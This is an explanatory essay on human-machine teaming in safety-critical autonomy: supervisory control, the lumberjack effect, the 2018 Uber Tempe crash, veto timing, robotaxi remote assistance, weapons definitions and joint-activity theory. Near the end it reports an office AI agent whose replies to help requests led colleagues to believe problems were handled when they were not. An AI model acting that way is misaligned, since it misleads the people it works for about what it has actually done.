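# Human-machine teaming in safety-critical autonomous systems: transparency, augmented cognition and coordination

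## The problem of supervising an autonomous machine

Human-machine teaming is an approach to designing autonomous machines, such as drones, aircraft automation and driverless vehicles, so that they work as partners with the people responsible for them. Person and machine share goals and information, adjust to each other and make some decisions jointly. The approach belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, and it matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Its supporters offer it as an answer to the long-standing problem that people are poor at watching for rare failures in machines that run by themselves nearly all the time.

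### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Automation gives a machine a function that a person would otherwise perform. Autonomy is the freedom to act independently, and it makes little sense as a single quantity. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* divides it into two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what. A spacecraft that puts itself into safe mode when it detects a fault has a great deal of autonomy to protect itself, even if it has none over where it goes.

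The operator is the person responsible for the machine while it works, whether from the cockpit or from a desk in another country. Her job is usually supervisory control, which means that she sets goals and monitors while a computer repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the readings with the goal and moves the controls. An airline pilot exercises supervisory control when she dials in an altitude and lets the autopilot hold it. The term goes back to a 1934 study of factory workers, and Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 work helped to establish it for people and computers. It now describes a good deal of flying. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, cites the 2022 flight of a fully autonomous Black Hawk helicopter as a sign of where the military pilot's job is heading.

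Sheridan and Verplank also ranked the ways of dividing a decision between person and computer. Low on the scale, the computer offers options. Higher up, it picks one and carries it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the top it decides alone. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. On a search drone, the cameras acquire images, software marks a shape as a probable person, a planner chooses where to look next, and the autopilot flies there. Designers can automate each function to a different level, so a drone might fly itself but leave a person to choose where it searches. *What to Automate* (2014) notes that designers have traditionally fixed both the function and the level in advance, with results that include unexpected losses of efficiency and safety.

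To supervise a machine, operators need situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and projecting what comes next. A drone operator might see that the battery reads 30 percent, realise that this is low for the headwind, and work out that the aircraft will not make it home. Operators also need a manageable workload, which is the mental demand of the task relative to their capacity. Both overload and underload cause mistakes. Vogl and colleagues trace back to 1980 the observation that operators with too little to do become bored and less vigilant.

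### What automation leaves for the person

The classic statement of the difficulty is *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to eliminate her, but leaves her the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hard ones. They also have little to do with one another, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

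Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare an operator to take over. Manual skill fades without use, particularly timing and the feel for how large a correction to make, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may make the process oscillate when she takes control. She also finds it harder to recall knowledge she rarely uses. And she lacks the current understanding of the plant that she would build up by controlling it. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to gain this understanding. An operator who must take over from an automatic controller in an emergency doesn't have that time. Something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual when hers has faded from lack of practice.

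An operator who is not controlling the machine still has to monitor it. Bainbridge drew on laboratory vigilance studies dating back to Mackworth (1950), which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms are the obvious remedy, but somebody has to notice when they fail. Plants also tried having operators keep logs, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller can even hide a worsening fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

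Bainbridge called checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a human operator. A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, so she cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. At best, she can judge whether the outcome looks acceptable. If the plant automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see what her acceptance is worth.

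Much of this argument rests on experience in one industry, and little data supports parts of it. If it is right, more automation should improve ordinary performance, weaken the operator's grasp of the situation, and make things worse when the automation fails.

### What experiments found

Researchers use the term "out-of-the-loop performance problem" for an operator's weakened ability to take over from automation. SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divides the problem into difficulty detecting that the system has failed and difficulty understanding what state it is in. One of its examples is the Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have selected a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute while believing they had selected an angle of 3.3 degrees.

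Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the problem in a laboratory experiment, reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. The experimenters varied how much control each person kept, then made the expert system fail and timed the person's decisions. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and intermediate levels of automation gave the best results. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing, because people who work out a decision themselves stay more aware of the situation than people who review someone else's decision.

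That was one experiment with one task, and other experiments had conflicting results. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) therefore pooled 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it was at a higher level or if it applied to a later function in the sequence from acquiring information to acting. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed Kendall's tau, a correlation between rank orders that runs from −1 to +1.

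| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments with data | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction that Bainbridge's argument suggests. Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall further.

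The evidence is strongest for automation's benefit in routine work and weaker for its effects on workload and situation awareness. The workload result just missed statistical significance, and in two of the twelve experiments, including Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), operators rated their workload higher with more automation. Research on cars is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies find that partly automated driving leaves drivers with a workload unsuited to the task, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving. Five of the eleven experiments on situation awareness showed a loss, four showed no effect and two showed a gain. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some operator errors,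 such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so their measure doesn't capture awareness alone.

For a designer, the most useful finding from Onnasch and colleagues is that the harm seems to begin when automation selects the action as well as analysing information. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the benefit in routine work rose to +0.68, while the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. Only two of the six measured performance after a failure, but the result fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since choosing the action is the part that keeps a person mentally active. Onnasch and colleagues conclude that no level of automation provides the benefit without a drawback, and that where recovery from failure is a serious concern, the operator should keep some part in deciding and acting.

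Researchers dispute how far these findings apply to real cockpits and control rooms. The participants were students in all but four of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a paper by Kaber, doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that researchers would learn more by studying complex work directly and drawing principles from it. This seems a fair warning against deriving design rules from a table of correlations, but the basic worry remains because accident investigators keep finding the same pattern outside the laboratory.

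### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat in the driver's seat with instructions to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. Engineers would say she was "on the loop", meaning that the car acted by itself unless she stepped in.

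The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
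| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software labels her a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Label switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Label changes to "bicycle", still outside the path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Label returns to "other", partly in the lane; software plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Label returns to "bicycle", now fully in the path; software holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
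| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, but the software failed to track the pedestrian because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. After each change, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement. The software also had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

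Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it slowed gently and left the rest to the operator, whom it had not alerted when the delay began. Bainbridge had already written in 1983 that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

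The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down, and glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone.

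The NTSB described the Uber operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a system rarely fails and people come to rely on it too much. She had completed that loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and the company's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. Uber checked its camera recordings infrequently, usually after somebody had reported a possible infraction, but still caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. One crash cannot prove that the automation made her inattentive, and she chose to stream a programme during her shift. But a safety plan that works only if no operator ever makes that choice is weak, and the NTSB listed the company's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

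Uber had also removed other protections. A second employee rode in each car until the autumn of 2017, when the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. In simulations that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its automatic braking would have avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of the crash and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber brought back the second employee, left Volvo's braking on, and installed a camera that raises an alert when the operator looks away for several seconds.

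Those repairs are sensible and might well have been enough in Tempe, but they leave the operator's job as it was. The tablet on the dashboard showed her the route and the car's progress along it. Even if she had been watching the road, nothing in the car would have told her that the software had spent four seconds failing to settle on what was in front of it. She had no part in the driving until she had to take over completely. Human-in-the-loop control, in which the operator approves each step, is no use at 45 mph.

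The National Academies accept the common assumption that people and machines can do better together than either can alone, but only if the people can understand and predict the machine, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions using its information, and exert control in time. Human-machine teaming aims to design for those conditions from the start. Designers must find out whether a machine can do most of the work and still keep its operator informed and involved enough to take over when it fails.

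## In the loop, on the loop and teaming: how the three differ

Engineers have two standard ways of involving a person in a machine's decisions. In human-in-the-loop control, the machine stops at set points and cannot continue until a person decides. In human-on-the-loop control, as in the Uber car at Tempe, the machine continues unless the person monitoring it intervenes. Human-machine teaming is a third arrangement, in which the person and the machine share goals and make decisions jointly.

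People use all three terms loosely, so it helps to ask four questions about what a system actually does.

| | In the loop | On the loop | Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an action? | The person, by ordering or approving it | The machine | Either |
| What happens if the person stays silent? | The machine waits | The machine goes ahead | It depends on the task, and the machine takes note of the silence |
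| Does the machine keep a model of the person? | It doesn't need one | It doesn't need one | Yes, for example of her workload and how fast she replies |
| Who can revise the plan? | The person, at the set points | The machine, though the person can cancel or override | Either, while the work goes on |

The quickest test is whether the machine keeps working when the operator steps away. If it stops, she was in the loop, and if it carries on, she was on the loop at most. Teaming is harder to recognise from outside. The best sign of it is that the machine has a model of the operator, and even a simple record of which alerts she has answered, and how quickly, would be a start.

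As with levels of automation, the answers can differ within one machine. A search drone might choose its own route but need approval before it drops anything, so it makes more sense to ask the questions about each decision than about the whole aircraft.

### The flotation device

In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) compare the three arrangements using Drone Response, their system for sending several drones on emergency missions. Software on each drone runs a series of tasks, switching between them based on what the drone's sensors detect. A ground station coordinates the drones and relays messages. Responders follow the mission on maps and video, and can take over a drone with a handheld radio controller in an emergency.

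In one scenario, drones search for someone who is in danger of drowning. A drone finds the victim using computer vision and sends the location to the responders. It could also drop a flotation device, but if a rescue boat is about to reach the victim, the device could get in the crew's way and create a new danger.

With a human in the loop, the drone waits for a person to dispatch it and then requests input on particular tasks. It would not drop the device without an order. This protects the boat crew, but the victim would not get the device if the responder were too busy on the radio to give the order.

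With a human on the loop, the drone may start the delivery by itself, and the responder can cancel it. The victim gets help sooner, but the crew now depend on the responder noticing the delivery and cancelling it in time.

Under teaming, Cleland-Huang and colleagues want person and machine to use a shared understanding of the mission to weigh the options and decide together. Their description is rather general, so suppose that the drone is 40 seconds from the victim and the boat is a minute away. The drone's software has the victim's position and the remaining battery charge. The responder knows from the radio that the crew haven't spotted the victim yet. She sends the drone ahead with orders to hover clear of the boat and drop the device only if the crew have not reached the victim within 90 seconds. If the current then carries the victim away from the boat, the drone's planner proposes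 an earlier drop, so the responder and the drone have each changed the plan using information that the other lacked.

Drone Response also has a rule for when the drone may have found a victim and no responder replies. Its vision software gives each detected object two scores. The confidence score is the probability that the label is correct, and the reliability score accounts for image noise and for conditions unlike those in the training data. If reliability is low, the drone raises an alert, and a responder checks the video and confirms or rejects the sighting. If nobody replies within the waiting period, the system logs this and responsibility returns to the drone.

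So teaming can look like on-the-loop control when the person is absent, but it differs in how the software responds to her absence. Drone Response builds on MAPE-K, a standard design for self-adapting software that monitors, analyses, plans and executes using a shared store of knowledge. Cleland-Huang and colleagues extend the monitoring to the person's goals, instructions, workload and response times. If she starts replying more slowly, the software can change the type and frequency of its alerts.

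Handing the decision back to the drone is not always wise. In this case, the drone requested help because its own judgement was unreliable. If it goes on to track a floating log, it wastes some battery, but the same rule would be much harder to defend for a drop beside a boat. For each action, designers have to choose what the drone does when the operator doesn't respond, based on how much harm a mistake would cause.

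### The eight factors

The framework behind this work comes from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Developers rarely used the published guidance in real systems, so McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) reviewed the research literature and turned it into requirements under ten themes in the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*. Cleland-Huang and colleagues use eight of these themes and group them under three headings.

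| Heading | Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Observability | The operator can see what the machine is doing, how far it has got and on what grounds |
| | Predictability | She can tell what it will do next and what would change that |
| Augmented cognition | Directing attention | The machine alerts her to critical problems |
| | Exploring solutions | Both can generate and compare possible courses of action |
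| | Adaptability | Both can change course when something unexpected happens |
| Coordination | Directability | She can redirect the machine's resources, activities and priorities |
| | Calibrated trust | She can tell when to rely on the machine and when to check it |
| | Common ground | Both work from the same beliefs, assumptions and intentions, and keep them up to date |

MITRE's other two themes are information presentation, which covers making displays simple and understandable, and design process, which covers involving users and testing designs in realistic scenarios.

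Cleland-Huang and colleagues also made the factors apply in both directions. For McDermott and colleagues, observability means the person can see what the machine does. In the later version, the machine also receives information about what the person does, which brings the model of the person into the framework. Without that model, much of the table would describe any well-designed on-the-loop system, because every monitoring screen provides some observability and every cancel button provides some directability. The eight factors are therefore more useful as a designer's checklist than as a definition of teaming.

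People and machines can decide jointly without having equal authority. McDermott and colleagues hold that people are ultimately accountable for how the system performs, so they must be able to stop it, change its course, switch between levels of autonomy or take manual control.

MITRE calls its requirements evidence-based because each theme draws on several studies. Those studies give some support for the individual themes, but they don't show that a system with all eight works better than one with three. Cleland-Huang and colleagues take their worked examples from their own drones and warn that partnerships might look quite different with a single operator, a single machine or greater danger.

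### When a veto comes too late

An on-the-loop operator has a veto only if she can use it before the action is finished. Suppose a drone descends from 30 metres at 2 metres per second. It reaches the ground in 15 seconds. The operator gets an alert as the descent begins, and her response takes the following time:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Receiving the alert | 1 |
| Noticing it | 4 |
| Understanding the situation | 7 |
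| Deciding | 4 |
| Acting | 1 |
| Total | 17 |

Her command takes effect 2 seconds after the drone reaches the ground. The alert and the cancel button both worked and she did her job, but there was too little time for her veto to have any effect.

These numbers are invented, but designers can do the same calculation with measured ones, then either give the operator more time or reduce the time she needs, whichever is easier. Slowing the descent to 1.5 metres per second gives her 20 seconds, and so does sending the alert 5 seconds before the descent starts. If the drone hovers at 10 metres until she approves the landing, she has no deadline, but she is back in the loop for that step. A clearer display might shorten the 7 seconds she spends understanding the situation. The margin should be generous because, if 17 seconds is her average, she will often take longer.

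Software can use a model of the operator to decide when to alert her. If it has recorded that she usually takes 17 seconds to respond, it can calculate that a 15-second descent leaves her too little time for a veto, and alert her earlier. A record of response times would not have given the Uber operator enough warning at Tempe, but it might have prompted someone to redesign the alert.

The problem gets worse when one person supervises several machines. Robotics researchers estimate how many she can handle with a figure called fan-out:

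fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it before she can leave it. If a drone can manage alone for 48 seconds and then needs 12 seconds of her time, fan-out is 48 ÷ 12 + 1, or five drones. While she deals with one, the other four work unattended. By the time she has dealt with those four, 48 seconds have passed and the first drone needs her again.

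Five drones is the maximum, because it leaves her no spare time. If she also needs 3 seconds to remember what each drone was doing, interaction time rises to 15 seconds and fan-out falls to 4.2, which in practice means four drones. The formula also assumes that the drones need her one after another. With five drones, those needs can overlap, and she may be unable to use a veto that works well with one. If one drone begins its 15-second descent just as she starts a 12-second exchange with another, she has 3 seconds left for a response that takes 17.

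### Driverless cars that request advice

Driverless cars are hard to classify under these definitions because most of their operators deny that remote staff control the vehicles at all. In February 2026, Senator Markey's office asked seven US companies to describe their remote assistance, the service that helps a vehicle through confusing situations.

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff give information or advice when a truck requests it, for instance about an unusual road closure. They cannot steer, brake or accelerate. The truck's driving system acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its taxis, and adds that remote staff do not continuously monitor the vehicles.

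Unusually, the vehicle starts the exchange. At Motional, another of the seven, the car comes to a safe stop and sends a proposed plan with its request. The remote agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area.

If nobody answers, an Aurora truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars do something similar if they lose their connection. If remote help can't solve the problem, the car stays put and the company may send staff to it. The designers have therefore chosen in advance what the vehicle does when nobody responds. This is better than proceeding regardless, though a car that stops in an awkward place can also cause trouble.

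Either side can revise the plan, but the vehicle makes the final decision. May Mobility told the senator that its agents can suggest routes or approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour, and that the driving system can reject, adjust or delay these suggestions. This reverses McDermott and colleagues' rule that an accountable human must be able to override. A decent argument for the reversal is that the car has fresh sensor data, while the agent is watching a video feed from elsewhere. Aurora also points out that if its own staff can't drive a truck remotely, an intruder can't either.

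None of these companies describes a vehicle that keeps a model of the remote agent. They do watch their staff for fatigue and distraction, but through managers and workplace rules. May Mobility's agents, for example, take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and keep their phones out of reach.

Remote assistance of this kind hardly counts as teaming and is closest to in-the-loop control over a small class of decisions, although the machine can reject the person's answer. Nobody watches the car for the rest of the journey, so it isn't under on-the-loop control then either.

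Some companies let remote workers move the vehicle as well as give advice. At Waymo, only the US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Techyes reports that Tesla told the senator its remote workers occasionally drive the cars themselves at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. This is possible only because the cars rarely need help. If every car were on the road and each request took an agent 30 seconds, the agents could keep up with an average of one request per car about every 21 minutes. The 30 seconds is a guess, and requests presumably come in bunches, when a storm or a parade causes problems for many cars at once.

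The companies' figures on delay only partly answer Markey's question. He had asked how long it takes from a vehicle's request until a person begins to help, which includes noticing the request and getting to the right screen. Waymo gives only a median one-way signal delay, about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad, and May Mobility gives 100 to 140 milliseconds. The signal can be a small part of the total delay, as in the drone example, where it took 1 second of the 17.

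The companies' main assurance is that the vehicle will ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office notes that they all made this claim, and that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on it. If a car can follow bad advice into danger, remote agents influence safety more than the word "advice" suggests, which greatly strengthens the case for limiting their workload and measuring their response times.

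### Weapons

US military policy draws similar distinctions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. Under its definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed to let operators end an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

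Before launch, a semi-autonomous weapon resembles in-the-loop control, because it attacks nothing until the operator has chosen a target. The resemblance can end at launch, since the category includes some homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch and keep going if the operator does nothing.

Operator-supervised weapons correspond to on-the-loop control, but their definition also requires that the operator be able to intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. If she needs 17 seconds to stop an engagement that causes unacceptable damage in 15, the weapon arguably doesn't qualify, even if it has a stop button.

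Neither category depends on whether the weapon keeps a model of its operator or whether weapon and operator can both revise the plan, so the directive has no category that corresponds to teaming. This is reasonable for a policy about who selects targets, but it means a weapon can meet the definition of operator supervision while giving its operator very little help in supervising.

The definitions may change soon, if they haven't already. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July, while the update was pending, for tightening the existing terms, which people routinely conflate. The Congressional Research Service (2026) finds no agreed definition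 of lethal autonomous weapons in international forums, so there is no firmer international standard to adopt instead.

### The objection to "loop"

Some researchers think better definitions won't fix these terms. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "loop" blurs the difference between being informed and being in control. If a colleague keeps you in the loop about a project, she sends you information and normally expects you to do nothing. A control loop runs from sensors to a controller to the parts that act, and a person in it changes what happens. A company that advertises a "human in the loop" can let customers believe the person has control when that person only receives information.

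Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. The phrase reassures people about bias, errors and accountability without anyone having to explain what the human does. Companies have another reason to mention a human, since some rights under European data-protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Wilson and colleagues also cite the technology-policy researcher Ben Green, who argues that human-oversight policies can help agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm.

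Wilson and colleagues also object that most decision systems contain no loop. A system that recommends whether to approve a loan takes in data from many sources and produces a decision, which doesn't routinely flow back to those sources. For robots, they reproduce Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control as a genuine case of a human in the loop, so the metaphor is accurate for a drone or a car. Even then, having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee safety. The Uber car had a control loop and a person who could have braked, but she didn't prevent the crash.

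The four questions address much of this. Someone who is merely informed starts nothing and can't revise the plan, and her silence has no effect. A supplier who has to answer the questions for each decision will find it hard to pass her off as a controller.

The four questions don't cover all of this, because they describe how a system is supposed to work. An operator who needs 17 seconds to use a 15-second veto gives the same four answers as one who needs 5. The questions also leave out whether an operator with full authority to approve an action has enough information to judge whether she should. Wilson and colleagues want evidence that the person's involvement has an effect, and propose studying how often people who are supposedly in the loop override the machine and how often they go along with it. A designer who has answered the four questions still needs that evidence and the operator's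 response time.

### The Chinese ship

A recent military case shows the problem of approving something without knowing enough about it. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier in the year because of a flawed intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with AI. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

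Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce the report, and stopped the operation.

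By the four questions, people were firmly in the loop. The analyst started the inquiry, commanders had to order the boarding and could change the plan at any point, and no machine would have boarded the ship if people had done nothing. Yet the officials who began preparing the operation apparently didn't know that a chatbot had identified the cargo, so they had no particular reason to check the identification. Their approval at that stage was nominal in the sense that matters to Wilson and colleagues, because it added a human decision but no check on the machine's error.

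The evidence is thin, though. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says that CNN's report does not make clear exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light, whereas the Hindustan Times gives a fairly definite account of both. One could also read the story as a success for human review, since somebody caught the mistake before anyone boarded.

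Keating thinks this looks like a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated information too much and miss problems the system hasn't flagged. That seems likely, but we can't be sure without knowing what the analyst checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

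Directive 3000.09 might not have helped, because its categories concern weapons and the chatbot was not a weapon. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A simpler remedy for this case would be to label the conclusion as the chatbot's and attach the manifest so the next reader could check the conclusion.

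## Can a machine be a team member?

When supporters of human-machine teaming call a machine a team member, most of them are recommending a way to build it, and they leave open what kind of thing it is. Their argument has four premises:

1. The work of the person and the work of the machine are interdependent.
2. Interdependent work goes well only if the parties can predict each other, redirect each other and keep up common ground, meaning shared and current beliefs about the task.
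3. Interfaces built for approving actions or watching for failures don't supply these things.
4. A machine can supply its share of them.

Much of the argument that designers should build machines as team members comes from *Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) and the longer study behind it, *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004).

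### Interdependent work

Klein and colleagues describe work as a joint activity when the parties intend to work together and each one's actions depend on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are working in parallel rather than jointly, and so are two researchers who each write half of a paper and join the halves at the end.

People can also rely heavily on something without engaging in joint activity with it. The National Academies give the example of an infantry soldier, who depends on a gun, a helmet and a map but shares no understanding with them.

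Interdependence is required when neither party can finish the job alone. Suppose a drone and a ground crew are looking for an injured hiker. The crew can't search the whole area before dark, and the drone can't carry the hiker out. Interdependence is opportunistic when one party could manage alone but would do better with help. The drone could search the area in a fixed pattern, but a ranger who knows that lost hikers tend to follow a certain stream could send it there first.

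Designers can easily neglect opportunistic interdependence, because the drone will pass its tests even if the ranger has no way to share her tip. But this interdependence can become required at short notice. At Tempe, the Uber operator's view of the road added little for 19 minutes. Then the software failed to track the pedestrian, and the car suddenly depended on the operator.

The Tempe case also shows a weakness in the first premise, since the car needed nothing from its operator for almost the whole trip. The premise fits a rescue, where person and machine both have plenty to do, much better than it fits a driverless taxi that occasionally requests advice. The National Academies cite Johnson, Vignatti and Duran (2020) for the view that more capable machines need more coordination. That may be true of machines that work among people, but a taxi that got better at handling road closures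 would presumably need its remote staff less.

### The basic compact

Joint activity rests on what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to do the work of coordinating. They illustrate it with a two-car convoy, adapted from Cohen and Levesque (1991). Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice, who knows the way and lives nearby.

Alice now has to drive more slowly than she would like and give up a short cut too complicated to follow. If they haven't confirmed the arrangement, small surprises can end it. Bob may see Alice turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost, and leave, and Alice then circles back to look for him. Or Bob may take a wrong turn, and Alice may conclude that he has recognised the area and no longer needs her.

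The compact commits each party to giving up some short-term goals, repairing misunderstandings, and telling the other before dropping out. It doesn't require a common goal. Drivers on a highway coordinate even though each of them only wants to get home safely.

Keeping to the compact takes effort. In an Army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The display gave everyone the same information, but the brigade commander couldn't tell from it whether one of his staff had noticed the event, so he phoned to check.

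The evidence for this second premise comes mainly from studying people. Klein and colleagues started from an account of how conversation works and studied relay races, traffic and high-school football coaching. They warn that any single analogy can mislead. Still, the basic requirements seem likely to carry over to machines, because an operator can't plan her part of a shared task if she can't predict what her partner will do, whether that partner is a person or a machine.

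### What approval and monitoring leave out

In a simulator study by Sarter and Woods (2000), pilots programmed a landing on one runway, including altitude limits at points along the way. Air traffic control then switched them to the parallel runway. When a pilot entered the new runway, the flight computer deleted the altitude limits, although they still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display.

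Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who did, 12 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. Klein and colleagues, who retell the study, point out that a human colleague would have known the limits still mattered.

When ice forms on a wing, an autopilot can correct for the uneven lift until it nears its limits, and the crew take over late. This is an example of the hidden compensation that Bainbridge described. Klein, Woods and colleagues note that an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to trigger too early or too late because it does not account for context.

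Better monitoring displays would fix part of this. A message reading "altitude limits deleted" would probably have helped most of those pilots, and adding one doesn't require calling the flight computer a teammate. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name only two basic properties that designers must build in from the start, observability and directability. Their idea of observability includes showing what the automation will do next. Ordinary engineering can supply a good deal of both properties.

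The flight computer had no way to detect that the pilot was still relying on the old limits. So the third premise is true of many existing interfaces, and the machine's lack of information about the person is the hardest problem to fix with a better display.

### Whether a machine can keep its side

The fourth premise is the weakest, as its supporters recognised. Klein, Woods and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the compact that people make with each other. They imagined that machines might one day join a team the way a young child or a novice does, taking things literally and missing nuance.

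Their standard example of a machine's limits is out of date. Navigation software of the time could find the fastest route but not the least confusing one, which depends on what the driver already knows. A current chatbot can at least ask the driver which landmarks she recognises, but this does not show that it can keep to an agreement.

Some recent evidence comes from offices, where mistakes are rarely fatal. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at a large technology company that had placed an AI agent in more than 20 teams. The agent joined group chats, filed bug reports and scheduled meetings, often without a request. One user told it to reply less often. It agreed, but the user did not know where it had stored the instruction. In another team, when the agent replied to requests for help, colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing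 with the problem and stayed silent, even when the agent had not helped.

A human colleague who did that would be breaking the compact, which requires people to signal when they can't do their part. Seventeen interviews can't show how often this happens, and some of the paper's authors built the agent. But it seems that an agent can converse fluently enough to appear to have entered the compact, and then not follow through.

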